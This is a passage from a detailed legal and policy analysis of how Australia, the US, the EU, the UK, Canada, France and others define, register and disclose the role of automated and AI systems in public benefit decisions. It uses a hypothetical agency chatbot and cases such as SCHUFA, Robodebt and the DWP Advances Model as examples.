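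The difficult phrase is "substantially and directly related". Parliament's explanatory memorandum calls a program's contribution substantial if it is "a key factor in facilitating the human's decision making", and direct if it has a direct connection with making the decision. In one OAIC example, an Excel formula that scores callers to a domestic violence hotline counts if the score is a key factor in whom staff call back first. In another, a formula that only works out someone's age from a date of birth may be directly related to the decision but is not substantially related.

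The OAIC's guidance goes somewhat further than "key factor" by also explaining "substantial" as "real or of substance and not insubstantial or nominal", a much lower standard. The phrase comes from a 1979 case about financial loss in a trade dispute, in which the judge said he did not need to reach a concluded view. One of the OAIC's examples lowers the standard further. A program ranks scholarship applicants, and a panel makes the final choice and may disregard the ranking. The ranking still counts because the panel considers it.

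That example nearly settles the case of GPTea. The regulator had asked the public in its issues paper whether the chatbot counts as part of the decision. If a ranking counts even though the panel may ignore it, a recommendation that staff base their decisions on must count too.

The guidance lists factors for less obvious cases: how much officials rely on the output, whether they can override it and how often they are likely to, whether it advises them or determines the decision, whether they can see how the program produced it, and how deeply the program is built into their work. One example concerns a marketplace whose staff can reverse the suspension of a seller's account but rarely do. To apply these factors well, agencies would need to count how often their officials override the output.

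The OAIC's statement of 30 September, *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026), describes the duty as covering programs that "make or inform" significant decisions, which is looser than the wording of the Act. *Automated decision making transparency* (2026), by the law firm Allens, notes that the OAIC's guidance is not binding but shows how the regulator will read the law. A court could return to the "key factor" test and exclude a ranking that a panel glanced at and set aside.

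Once a program counts as part of a decision, the agency's privacy policy must state the kinds of personal information the program uses, the kinds of decisions it makes by itself, and the kinds for which it does something substantially and directly related to the decision. Agencies may group similar decisions if the result is meaningful to a reasonable person. They may leave out commercially confidential information, but the OAIC reads this exception narrowly, and an agency cannot use it to hide the fact that it uses a program. The OAIC acknowledges that the duty creates no obligation to notify anyone and no right to contest a decision.

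### Tests written for AI

The United States has no general federal statute on automated decisions by public bodies. In April 2025 the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21, which binds federal agencies. It treats AI as "high-impact" when its output serves as a "principal basis" for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects. The "principal basis" wording comes from a 2024 memorandum that M-25-21 replaced. Agencies must test high-impact systems before use, complete an impact assessment and continue to monitor the systems.

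The "principal basis" test resembles Australia's "key factor" test but sounds more demanding, since a decision can have several key factors but only a few principal ones. The memorandum applies whether or not a person oversees the decision, so adding a reviewer does not automatically exempt a system. It also presumes that AI used to decide on critical federal benefits is high-impact. It does not cover state agencies, which run much of American welfare.

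The EU's AI Act works from a list. Annex III of the Act names high-risk uses, among them evaluating whether people are eligible for essential public benefits and services. Article 6(3) then exempts a system on the list if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". This covers systems intended for

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into categories
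- improving the result of work that a person has already completed
- detecting departures from earlier patterns of decisions, as long as the system does not replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review
- a task preparatory to the assessment, such as indexing or translating files.

The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people. The provider, normally the company that makes the system, assesses whether the exemption applies and must document that assessment before sale. The exemption therefore depends on how the provider intends the system to be used, before anyone has seen how officials use it. An agency could buy a tool intended for indexing files and later treat the index as a list of what its officials need to read.

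The AI part of the EU's digital package was adopted as law on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*. The law postponed the duties for the uses listed in Annex III from August 2026 to December 2027. European agencies therefore have the classification before the obligations that depend on it take effect.

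Both the American memorandum and the AI Act exclude software that only follows rules written by people, while the other tests do not depend on the technology. A benefits agency that replaced GPTea with a long decision tree could fall outside the two AI tests while giving its staff the same recommendations.

### One chatbot under six tests

The table shows the result each test would give if it applied to NACIA. The middle column shows the results with the recommendation removed and only the summary left.

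| Test | GPTea summarises and recommends | GPTea only summarises | If it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, GDPR Article 22: "solely" | Counts if staff draw strongly on the recommendation | Rarely counts | The agency needs one of the exceptions |
| UK, 2025 Act: no "meaningful human involvement" | Counts if staff approve without real review | Rarely counts | The agency must provide safeguards |
| Canada: "makes or supports" | Counts | Counts | Impact assessment, and duties that grow with the impact |
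| Australia: "substantially and directly related" | Counts | Probably counts if staff rely on the summary | A description in the privacy policy |
| US, M-25-21: "principal basis" | Presumed to count | Counts if the summary is the main thing staff read | Testing, impact assessment and monitoring |
| EU, AI Act Article 6(3): exemption for minor tasks | High-risk | Exempt if the summary is only preparatory and does not profile | Duties for provider and agency from December 2027 |

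Only Canada has a firm yes in both columns. Under the European and British data protection tests, whether the recommendation counts depends on how staff behave, so the answer could change from month to month or differ between two offices using the same software.

If GPTea's summary left out a crucial document, as in the earlier example of the landlord's letter, hardly anyone would call the resulting refusal solely automated. In Canada, however, the directive would have covered the system before it went into use because it writes summaries.

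Under the AI Act, whether the exemption covers a summarising tool could depend on the wording of its summaries. Condensing ten medical reports into one page is close to preparation. But if the program adds that the applicant "appears able to live independently", it has evaluated her health, which is profiling, and the exemption no longer applies. Generative AI adds sentences like this unprompted, so a provider would be unwise to claim the exemption without testing how often its tool does so.

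### Narrow tests and broad ones

Critics usually object that a narrow test encourages agencies to add a token human reviewer. If rights and duties depend on a decision being solely automated, an agency can easily avoid them by giving someone 30 seconds to approve each file. This may leave the applicant worse off than full automation would, since she loses the safeguards and gets no real review. SCHUFA and the British word "meaningful" both make this harder to do, but the applicant must still prove how officials work inside an agency she cannot see into. Studies of how officials use such systems also cast doubt on whether a nominal reviewer changes much.

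People with Disability Australia's *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026) recommends that agencies never use automation to limit an official's choices so tightly that the official cannot decide fairly. The aged-care assessors who cannot override their tool's result are constrained in much the same way.

There is also a case for narrower tests. The Governance Institute of Australia (2026) wanted the Australian duty limited to programs that "think, act or learn autonomously", so that organisations would notice where they needed human oversight. Gilbert + Tobin's *Automated decision making transparency under the Privacy Act* quotes the Australian Chamber of Commerce and Industry, which objected that the definition of a computer program covers everyday software. If an agency has to describe every spreadsheet, few people will read the document, and those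 who do could miss the system that refuses people. The OAIC also warns against detail that obscures the purpose of disclosure.

A narrow test can also improve agencies' behaviour. If genuine review exempts an agency from a prohibition, the agency has a reason to fund it. Under Canada's test, the system counts with or without genuine review, so agencies don't have this incentive.

The objection about spreadsheets is weaker than it sounds. Gilbert + Tobin reply that the words "substantially and directly" narrow the Australian duty, and the regulator's example of calculating an age supports this. Canada likewise excludes plain calculations and clear statutory rules. That leaves spreadsheets like the hotline's, in which a formula influences who gets help first. There seems to be little reason to tell callers less about that formula because it was written in Excel.

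The exclusion of arithmetic needs scrutiny. Robodebt, the Australian scheme that unlawfully demanded money from hundreds of thousands of benefit recipients, relied on a simple calculation that spread a person's annual income evenly across the fortnights of the year. The division was correct, but the scheme wrongly assumed that people had earned their money evenly, which was a judgement about their lives and about the law. An agency that looked only at the operation would have classified it as a calculation. Considering what depended on the result would have ruled out that classification.

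The Governance Institute's narrower definition would not cover GPTea, because NACIA's staff always have oversight. That seems wrong for a disclosure duty that requires only a few sentences in a privacy policy. But if Article 22, which is a prohibition, covered every system that supports a decision, European officials would need legislation before they could use a search tool on a case file. Using a broad test for disclosure and a narrower one for a ban or a demanding approval would resolve much of the disagreement about breadth.

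A broad test makes disclosure less precise. Australian privacy policies will have to separate decisions that a program makes by itself from those to which it contributes substantially, but the law requires no finer distinction. NACIA could truthfully list "eligibility for aged-care support" in the second group whether GPTea summarised files, recommended refusals or chose which applicants NACIA's staff considered first.

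## Stating the role in public registers

In October 2025 the OAIC tested whether an ordinary person could find out, with a few simple searches, that an Australian agency automated its decisions. It reviewed the websites, AI transparency statements and freedom of information plans of 23 agencies that have the power to automate decisions under a total of 64 statutes. Four agencies, the 17% mentioned earlier, disclosed that they used automation in decisions. Nine referred to automation without confirming that they used it, and ten did not mention it. None had published a policy on it.

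The 17% is not a compliance rate, because an agency may have the power to automate decisions without using it, and the OAIC did not ask the agencies what they used. It searched outside sources, such as media reports and independent reviews, and found signs of automation at two more agencies. On that evidence, four of the six agencies known or likely to automate decisions had disclosed it. The true share may be lower, because an outside search finds only systems that someone has already written about. The four agencies that disclosed automation were also unclear about how they used it.

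IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* reports that one regulator in the review stated that it did not use AI without human oversight, although its online portal calculated fees automatically. The statement could be accurate, because a fee calculator need not be AI, but a reader might well have concluded that a person checked everything. Agencies covered by the federal government's AI policy have had to publish such statements since February 2025. Researchers led from the University of Sydney found many of them hard to find or uninformative, according to ADM+S's *Government AI transparency statements hard to find, new report finds* (2026).

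A public register lists every system in one place and describes each on the same form, so readers do not have to search for them. Whether readers can tell a system's role depends on the questions in the form and on how fully public bodies answer them.

### What an entry must contain

The benefits department in the earlier example could truthfully write that it "uses machine learning to help officers find errors" whichever of the five roles its model had. To work out the role, a reader needs to know what the system produces, who sees it, what happens to a case after each possible output and what an official can do about it. The reader also needs rough numbers, especially for cases that no official opens. If the department used a cut-off, its entry could be as short as this:

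> The model scores every claim for the risk of error. Officers examine the claims that score above a cut-off, about 1,000 a month, and do not see the score. The computer pays the other 9,000, and no official reads them. The head of fraud control sets the cut-off.

This gives away neither the factors behind the score nor the value of the cut-off.

### The British standard, field by field

The UK's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) is a form that public bodies fill in for each tool, and the government publishes the completed records on GOV.UK. The first version came out in November 2021, and central departments have had to use it since February 2024. The form has a short first part for the general public and a longer second part for journalists, charities and others who want detail. The UK government's guidance for filling it in, *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard*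 (2023), illustrates each field with an invented council that uses software to allocate secondary school places.

The "process integration" field covers how the tool fits into the decision. The council explains that its software recommends an allocation, which the admissions team reviews before telling families. A department could use this field to state what it does with each possible output, but the guidance does not require the department to name a role or to account for cases that no official sees.

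The "Provided information" field covers what the tool shows the decision-maker. The council's officers see a proposed school for each child, an explanation of how different factors contributed, and a map of successful and unsuccessful applicants' homes. These details help a reader distinguish assisting from advising, because a map is material for a decision while a named school is a proposed outcome.

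The council states under "human decisions and review" that staff "sense check" the allocation, schools look at their own lists and a director approves the result. Officers can override the software. The council counts these overrides, but the form does not require it to publish the number.

The last field relevant to the role is "appeals and review". Parents have two weeks to appeal and are likely to succeed only if they show that the council misapplied its admissions criteria. Those criteria partly depend on a travel time estimated by a supplier's neural network. The council lets parents look up the estimate before they apply, so they can question it while a correction could still affect the decision.

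Even this model answer describes the tool's role differently from field to field. In the summary the tool "assigns each child to a school", under process integration it "makes a recommendation", and under frequency of use it "makes approx. 3000 decisions" a year. The first and third descriptions fit a determining role, and the second fits an advisory one. The word "recommendation" may understate the tool's role, because officers could not easily override many results. Moving a child to a full school would mean taking a place from another child.

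A tool's inclusion in the register does not show what role it plays. The UK government's *Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) Mandatory Scope and Exemptions Policy* (2024) requires a department to publish a record if a tool interacts directly with the public or has a "significant influence" on a decision-making process that affects them. Significant influence includes meaningfully assisting the process, fully automating it, triage and scoring. A tool that summarises the public's submissions for decision-makers is in scope, while a civil servant's use of Microsoft Copilot to summarise a meeting is not. This broad scope suits a disclosure duty, but departments have to use the record's individual fields to explain what each tool does.

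### The record for the Advances Model

The DWP's Advances Model screens requests for early payment of Universal Credit. It is a good test of the form because it affects people who are short of money. According to Counsel, the department has used it since about 2022. In April 2025 a minister told Parliament that the department was still finalising its records (Western, 2025, *Department for Work and Pensions*). The published record, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, is dated 16 December 2025.

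According to the record, the model estimates the probability that a request is fraudulent, and a member of staff reviews each request it classes as high risk and decides whether to pay. The reviewer sees neither the score nor whether the model made the referral, and the department mixes in requests from a control group. The model therefore affects claimants by selecting them for review, not by advising the reviewer. How well the mixing hides the source of a referral depends on the proportion of control cases, which the department does not give. If nine in ten referrals came from the model, staff would soon guess where most of them came from.

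The record is inconsistent about human involvement. The department states that "there is always a human intervention and decision" and, in the appeals field, that a human makes all payment decisions. But under model performance, it compares payment delays with those for requests that are "approved automatically". Most likely, a person decides every referred request, and the computer pays those that neither the model nor any other fraud control has flagged. If so, the model helps determine which requests a person reviews. A reader can work this out only by comparing a technical field with the two fields about deployment.

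The size of the role is harder to judge. The DWP withheld 17 fields, including the model's name and the scale of its use, under section 31 of the Freedom of Information Act, which protects law enforcement. It made 1.4 million advances to new claimants in 2024–25, and *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk*, by the civil liberties group Big Brother Watch, puts the number of people profiled in a year at around one million. Neither figure shows how many requests staff reviewed or refused. The record states that the median delay was one day longer for referred requests that staff then approved. That median shows little about the longest waits and excludes everyone whose request staff refused.

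The department also reports "minimal concerns" about discrimination and links to a longer assessment, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), published that July. But according to the assessment, the model referred non-UK nationals more often than UK nationals, although staff were no more likely to refuse them once referred. It also referred some age groups more often even though those referrals were less likely to be correct. The DWP decided to retrain the model because of these disparities. In the record, the department says only that it retrains the model if such disparities appear, so a reader who did not follow the link would not learn that they had appeared.

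### Counting the British records

The number of records has grown quickly. The Government Digital Service's *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (2025) reports 59 in May 2025, of which 53 were less than a year old. *Designing transparency for government AI* gives 125 by April 2026. The UK government's official list, *Find out how algorithmic tools are used in public organisations*, had at least 150 in early December 2026.

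Ministers have been less consistent about the number of records. Clark (2025), in *Public Sector*, told Parliament in July that there were over 70, but Murray (2025), in *Public Sector*, gave "over 36" in November. The lower figure was probably out of date, since it matches the total of 26 central and 10 local or devolved records that the Government Digital Service had described as recent in May.

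Nobody can calculate a compliance rate from these counts, because nobody knows how many records there should be. Departments identify their own tools, and by the end of 2025 they had published a record for every tool in scope that they had identified by March of that year. The exercise left out the public bodies attached to departments and any tool identified after March, so the Government Digital Service overstates its coverage when it describes it as giving "a full picture" of central government services. In February 2026, Murray told Parliament that no single mandated mechanism counts every AI tool in operation (*Government Departments*, 2026).

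Enforcement is also fairly weak. The duty is government policy, not law, and is enforced mainly through control over spending. According to Murray, a team must commit to publishing a record before it receives funds. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) describes a less strict requirement. Only certain spending requests, such as those rated high for risk and importance, need an explanation. A plan to publish is enough, and answering "no" does not lead to automatic rejection. A long-running tool that needs no new money may never go through this check.

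The total number of records is a poor guide to how well the register covers administrative decisions, because some records describe tools that have no bearing on decisions about people's cases. These include the Met Office's weather forecasting, the GOV.UK search engine and a tool that finds misuse of the tax authority's logo. The register also covers tools that are relevant to such decisions, such as one that estimates prisoners' risk of violence and one that judges the likely complexity of visitor visa applications.

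### Registers in other jurisdictions

New York City's Local Law 35 of 2021 requires annual reports on algorithmic tools. After public meetings in Queens libraries, the NYC Office of Technology & Innovation added a field for autonomy, which comes close to stating a tool's role directly. The field has four levels. An "informative" tool does not act on its output, which employees may use or disregard. A "supervised" tool acts only with an employee's explicit permission, a "monitored" tool acts unless an employee overrides it, and a "fully autonomous" tool acts with no intervention. The office's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) lists 86 tools for 2025, up from 55 the year before, reported by 19 of the 58 participating agencies.

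These levels work badly for rankings. The city's child welfare agency scores children in active investigations for their risk of severe harm, and its quality assurance unit reviews about 3,000 of roughly 50,000 investigations a year, starting with the highest scores. The agency labels this tool "informative", but staff in the unit never see the scores, so they cannot disregard them at will, and the ranking determines which investigations get a second look. The agency labels two of its other ranking tools differently. The one that helps managers choose which family conferences a specialist will attend is "supervised", and the one that groups service providers by the risk of the families they serve is "monitored". The agency's written descriptions are much more useful than these labels, which, like the engineers' levels of automation, do not show how a ranking affects which cases reach a person.

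US federal agencies publish annual inventories of their AI uses and mark those they consider high-impact. The mark partly indicates a system's role, because it depends on whether the output is a principal basis for a decision. But the descriptions can be thin. FedScoop's *HHS’s reported AI uses soar, including pilots to address staff ‘shortage’* found that the Department of Health and Human Services reported 65% more uses in 2025 than in 2024, over half of them pilots or not yet deployed. The department's civil rights office listed ChatGPT as a way to explain legal concepts and find patterns in court rulings during investigations. It gave staff shortages as the reason but did not explain how the tool would make up for missing staff. A reader cannot tell whether investigators use it to look up the law or to help them reach findings.

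Canada launched a federal AI register in November 2025 with more than 400 systems. An AI register can omit the rules-based programs that Canada's directive on automated decisions covers. The impact assessments that departments publish under the directive are a better source on a system's role, because departments must answer whether the system will only assist a decision-maker or replace a decision that a person would otherwise make.

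The Dutch algorithm register opened in December 2022 and has more than 1,000 entries from ministries, municipalities and other bodies. It includes a useful field for human intervention, but describing the childcare benefit risk model would also have required a field for the applications that no official examined.

Article 49 of the EU AI Act requires providers to register most of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III in an EU database before sale. Public authorities must also register their use of these systems. Entries about policing, migration and border control go into a section closed to the public. The duties for Annex III systems do not begin until December 2027, so there is no compliance record to assess yet.

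A provider that declares its system exempt, for example because the system only indexes files, must also register it, state which exemption applies and summarise its reasons. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed abolishing this requirement. The Council wanted to keep it, and it appears to have survived the amendments adopted in June 2026. It is worth keeping because the public would otherwise have no record of a classification that providers make themselves. However, a public authority does not have to register its use of an exempt system, so the database would not show whether officials had begun to use it differently.

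### Recording the whole process

Jennifer Cobbe, Michelle Seng Ah Lee and Jatinder Singh argued in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (2021) that public bodies should record far more than a register contains. They held that explaining a model does not explain a decision, because people also choose the problem, buy or build the system, select the data, set the conditions of use and act on the output. An error in any of these steps can produce an unlawful result even when the model works as designed. Courts reviewing administrative decisions already look at the process as well as the outcome. Cobbe, Lee and Singh therefore want public bodies to keep records at every stage, from commissioning and model building through decision-making to any later investigation, in a form suited to the people who will need them. They call this reviewability.

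Suppose the DWP refuses a woman an advance and she challenges the refusal. From the public register, her lawyer can learn that a model refers high-risk requests to staff. But the lawyer also needs to know whether the model referred her request, which version and cut-off applied that day, what the officer looked at and what reason the officer recorded. Only logs made at the time could show this. Commissioning records would show who chose the cut-off and how many wrongly delayed payments they were prepared to accept.

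Reviewability also has drawbacks. Detailed logs hold more data about claimants and let managers monitor their staff closely. The public body also chooses what to log, so informal habits, such as a team's belief that a certain kind of referral is always fraud, may go unrecorded. Still, a court needs evidence of what happened to one person, and a register on its own can only describe what is supposed to happen in general.

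### Objections to publication

Public bodies most often object that people will game the system. The DWP at first withheld its fairness analysis of the Advances Model because, the Public Law Project reports, it feared publication would "allow fraudsters to understand how the model operates". But it published an assessment of the model in July 2025 and kept using it. The concern is reasonable for the factors in a score and the value of a cut-off, and for this reason the UK government advises departments to be careful about publishing technical design and data. It adds that information about how a tool fits into the wider decision may still be safe to release. Knowing that an officer reviews flagged requests does not help anyone avoid a flag. Publishing the number of requests reviewed is riskier, since a fraudster who learned that staff looked at one in a hundred might take the chance. A department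 could instead publish a broad range, or the exact figure a year later.

Security is a weaker reason for withholding information. The UK government's guidance allows departments to leave out details of a system's architecture, but it calls obscurity a weak defence and warns that a tool put at risk by this level of disclosure probably has faults that need fixing anyway.

Suppliers may also claim trade secrets. The British form requires only general technical information. The UK government expects companies that sell tools for decisions about the public to accept this level of disclosure, and it tells departments to make that clear when they invite bids. Suppliers have little basis for claiming that a system's role is a trade secret, because what officials do with a score is the public body's own information, even if a company owns the formula behind the score, as SCHUFA did.

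Preparing the records also takes staff time. Most teams need three to five hours to write a British record once they have the information, so at that rate 150 records would take at most 750 hours. Collecting the information takes longer, as do clearance by lawyers and managers and the reviews that the guidance recommends every few months. However, a department that has to work hard to find out what its own system does in a decision has a more serious problem than the time needed to complete a record.

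It is also doubtful whether anyone reads the records. BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, research with members of the public that informed the standard, found very little interest in the subject. Participants wanted the information to be available but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. Gavin Freeguard of the campaign group Connected by Data makes the same case for the records in an Open Government Partnership account.

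Expert scrutiny of a public register only works if the experts treat a record as a description of the tool and not as a certificate. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK, explained why it felt assured about the Advances Model. IMA (2026) lists as reasons its discussions with the Department for Work and Pensions about the fairness assessment and the department's publication of a record under the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard. But the team that checks these records before publication looks for plain language and completed fields, and the government says this check is "not an assurance exercise for the tool itself".

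## Telling the person affected

A claimant who has been refused needs to know what the system did in her case, which a public register does not record. She may have only a month to challenge the decision. The agency can tell her before it decides, in the decision letter, or later if she asks. An early notice lets her correct facts or ask for a person to handle her case, but only a notice written after the decision can describe what the system did.

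### Two notices for one refusal

In an earlier example, an officer refused a woman's claim after reading only an AI summary that left out a landlord's letter showing that she no longer lived with her former partner. Suppose that a risk score had also selected the claim for examination. The department could write to her like this:

> We have refused your claim because you live with a partner. AI may be used in processing claims. You can ask us to reconsider within one month.

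Or it could write:

> We have refused your claim because you live with a partner. A computer program scored your claim for the risk of error, and we sent the claim to an officer because of the score. Another program, which uses generative AI, summarised your file. The officer read the summary, which we enclose, but not the file. The officer did not see the score, and neither program recommended a result. You have one month to ask us to reconsider. If you do, a different officer will read your whole file.

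| Possible ground of appeal | "AI may be used" | Notice that states the role |
|---|---|---|
| She no longer lives with him | Visible from the reason given | Visible from the reason given |
| The officer never saw the landlord's letter | Hidden | Visible once she reads the summary |
| The officer did not make reasonable inquiries | Hidden | Visible, because the officer did not open the file |
| The score selected her unfairly | Hidden | Partly visible: she knows that a score selected her, but not why |
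| The officer just adopted a computer's recommendation | She may suspect it but cannot check | Ruled out, if the notice is accurate |

She could win her appeal with either notice, because she knows where she lives. But the first notice would probably lead her to assume that the department had read the landlord's letter and disbelieved it, and she might spend the month looking for better proof. With the second, she can point to the missing document. The last row helps the department because it prevents an argument that would have failed.

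The department could print "AI may be used" on every letter, including letters about claims that no AI touched, and the sentence would stay true even if the system's role grew. A notice stating whether an officer opened the file is harder to produce, because the department must have kept a record of it. Few departments would want to admit that the officer did not open the file, so having to disclose this might lead them to have officers read it.

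### France: a mention first, the role on request

French law requires the administration to tell people that an algorithm was used, and gives them a right to ask about it. Since 2016, article L. 311-3-1 of the code on relations between the public and the administration has required individual decisions based on algorithmic processing to include an explicit mention of it. The duty covers both partly and fully automated decisions, whether they use ordinary calculations or machine learning. The government had opposed a compulsory mention, but the Senate insisted on it because a right to ask about an algorithm is of little use to people who do not know that one was used.

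The details are in the Premier ministre's *Décret no 2017-330 du 14 mars 2017* (2017). The mention must give the purpose of the processing and explain how to obtain its rules and main characteristics. It does not have to state the system's role. For that, the claimant must make a request, and the agency then owes her, in an intelligible form:

- the degree and mode of the processing's contribution to the decision
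- the data processed and their sources
- the parameters and, where applicable, their weighting, as applied to her situation
- the operations that the processing carried out.

The decree's phrase "degree and mode" is close to the idea of a role, but the decree gives no scale for either. A good answer to the claimant in the example would be that a score selected her claim, a summary replaced her file, and neither the score nor the summary proposed an outcome. An agency could also answer "partial, as decision support", which would arguably comply with the decree but tell her almost nothing.

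The third item is hard to provide for machine-learning systems. France's public ombudsman, the Defender of Rights, cites the legal scholar Winston Maxwell in *Algorithms, AI systems and public services* (2024). Maxwell considers that existing methods can only approximate the weight of each factor in a trained model. The ombudsman concludes that agencies must take the duty to provide this information into account when they decide whether to use such a model, even for part of a decision.

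The agency may withhold information that would reveal a legally protected secret. A special law also exempts Parcoursup, the university admissions platform, to keep the deliberations of teaching staff confidential. If the agency does not reply within a month, its silence counts as a refusal. Waiting for a reply can therefore use up half of the two months that French law usually allows for challenging an administrative decision in court. After a refusal, the claimant can turn to Cada, the commission on access to administrative documents, but its opinions do not bind the agency.

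In 2023, researchers used these rights to request information about 14 public and private algorithms, from a metro turnstile to a model of tax fraud risk (Ducros, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025, *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes*). Only six requests received an answer on the substance. Five were refused, and in response to the sixth, the public employment service sent the source code it used to prioritise jobseekers' emails. Fourteen requests are too few to give a compliance rate, and they were made under several different laws. But these applicants knew which articles of law to cite, and most claimants do not.

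### The Constitutional Council's ruling of 2018

In 2018 the French parliament allowed agencies to make individual decisions based on an algorithm alone. A group of senators challenged the law, arguing that agencies would stop judging individual situations and could not know which rules a self-learning algorithm had applied.

The Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018* (2018) upheld the law but relied on strict conditions. The administrative decision must mention the algorithm, and the agency must disclose the algorithm's main characteristics on request. The person affected must be able to appeal to the administration, which may not rely only on the algorithm when it answers. The algorithm may not process sensitive data, such as health records.

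The Council derived two further limits from the duty to explain. If an agency cannot disclose how an algorithm works without revealing a protected secret, it may not use that algorithm as the sole basis for a decision. It also may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the agency's control and validation, because the agency must be able to explain in detail how it treated the person. The second limit would probably allow a model that staff retrain and approve before each release, but not one that adjusts itself from case to case.

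These limits apply only when the algorithm decides alone, so an agency can keep a model secret if it leaves the decision to an official. The national family benefits fund, CNAF, scores recipients for the risk of an overpayment. Cada advised against disclosing the current model because its variables and coefficients would show fraudsters what the fund looks for, but supported disclosing the variables of retired versions. The fund published its source code only in January 2026. According to Clubic's *La CAF révèle enfin comment fonctionne l'algorithme qui déclenche les contrôles* (2026), the score flags files with a risk of overpayment above €600 over six months, and an inspector decides whether to check them. La Quadrature du Net's *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) reports that 25 organisations were by then asking the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, to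 ban the scoring.

### Nullity when the mention is missing

Agencies were slow to add the mention, and in 2018 the Senate's law committee proposed that any decision without it should be void. The government took up the idea but put the penalty in the article on fully automated decisions, although the explanatory note to the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement no 10* (2018) acknowledged that the duty to include a mention applies more widely. The penalty took effect on 1 July 2020, as Etalab (2020), the government's data office, told agencies. The law sets no penalty for a partly automated decision without a mention.

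Ducros and colleagues collected 163 judgments from June 2022 to August 2024 in which someone invoked article L. 311-3-1. All but two concerned social benefits, and most of these involved demands for repayment. Only one court annulled a decision because the mention was missing.

In almost all the other cases, the courts separated the score that led to a check from the demand for repayment that followed. They reasoned that the demand did not rest on an algorithm because an inspector had made it. In eight judgments, the courts applied the duty only to decisions based solely on an algorithm, a limit that is not in the article. In five, including one from the Conseil d'État, they accepted that it covers decisions based on an algorithm "in whole or in part". In thirty-seven, they treated the required mention of the algorithm as a formality that does not affect whether a decision is lawful.

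In five judgments, courts faulted claimants for not proving that an algorithm had been used. This is hard to defend, because claimants would have learned of it from the disclosure that was missing. French administrative courts do not normally require one party to produce evidence that only the other holds.

The exception came from the tribunal of Cergy-Pontoise in December 2022. The local benefits fund had not denied using an algorithm, and the tribunal reasoned that an inspector's investigation does not rule out using an algorithm to calculate what a person owes.

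The distinction between selection and decision makes some sense. If a woman was in fact overpaid, how the fund found out does not change what she owes. According to the study's table, more than 60 of the cases succeeded at least partly on other grounds, so many claimants did not need the argument about the mention. But the distinction means that nobody has to tell her that a score led to the check. Ducros and colleagues suggest that claimants might do better to challenge the selection itself, relying on the SCHUFA judgment, in which the EU's Court of Justice treated a credit score as a decision. They found no French ruling on the point.

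The claimant whose summary left out the landlord's letter would probably lose too, because a French tribunal could easily find that the officer based the refusal on their own judgement rather than the summary.

Extending nullity to partly automated decisions would formally close this gap. It would also give every agency a reason to add a vague mention of algorithms to all its letters, since even a vague mention would avoid the penalty. An agency that lost a case could often reissue the same decision with the mention added. Nullity would do more good if it also applied when an agency failed to state the automated system's role on request.

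### Notice before and explanation after

Canada's directive requires departments to give notice before a decision and an explanation after it, whether or not the claimant asks. In the text in force in April 2024, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat required departments using systems at level II or above to announce, through every channel they use to serve the public, that an automated system would make the decision "in whole or in part". This wording does not specify the system's role, since it covers both a system that summarises files and one that refuses claims.

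The explanation given after the decision is more useful. For systems with little impact, the department publishes a general explanation of common results. For systems with more impact, it must give the client an explanation whenever it refuses a benefit or service or takes regulatory action. The explanation must cover the system's role, the data and criteria it used, its output and the main factors behind the decision. The department must also tell the client how to challenge the result.

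This would give the claimant most of the information in the second notice. However, the directive is weak on enforcement. It is an internal government policy, and the consequences it sets out for a breach fall on departments and their staff. It has no equivalent of the French nullity rule, so a client who received no explanation would have to rely on general administrative law.

Western Australia's Privacy and Responsible Information Sharing Act 2024 requires state agencies to tell people when they use an automated process to make a significant decision about them. The privacy principles that impose this duty took effect on 1 July 2026. The new federal principles require only a general description in a privacy policy.

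### Rights to an explanation in EU law

Under the GDPR, a person subject to a solely automated decision can ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice explained what this means on 27 February 2025, in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because, according to the agency's automated assessment, she was not creditworthy enough. The agency resisted explaining the assessment, citing trade secrecy.

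The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not understand the result from either. Telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. If the agency believes that the information contains trade secrets, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs her interest in access against the agency's interest in secrecy. National law must not impose a blanket ban on access in such cases.

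Suppose a department automatically refuses any claim that scores 60 or more, and a man's claim scores 65. He learns little from a list of several dozen factors. If the department tells him that his score would have been 55 had his June payslip not been missing, he can look for it. But this kind of explanation shows only what would have changed the score, not whether the department had a good reason to penalise missing payslips or to refuse claims at 60.

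The right also applies only to solely automated decisions, in SCHUFA's sense of the term. The EU's AI Act is meant to apply more broadly. If an agency uses one of the high-risk systems in Annex III to make or help make decisions about people, Article 26(11) will require it to tell them that it is using the system on them. The agency does not have to state the system's role in this notice, but under Article 86 a person whom such a decision significantly and adversely affects can obtain, on request, "clear and meaningful explanations of the role of the AI system" and of the main elements of the decision. Because Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide this right, it will matter most for partly automated decisions.

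The EU postponed several duties, including the one in Article 26(11), to 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which the postponement does not appear to cover, so its original date of 2 August 2026 seems to stand. Anyone who invoked it now would face a dispute over whether a system can be high-risk before the rules on high-risk systems apply. Authorities may also have longer to comply for systems they already use, since the Defender of Rights says the rules for Annex III systems will not all apply until 2030.

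Even then, an agency could argue that a tool that only summarises files is exempt because it performs a preparatory task. If the agency were right, neither article would help the claimant with the missing letter.

### What people want to know

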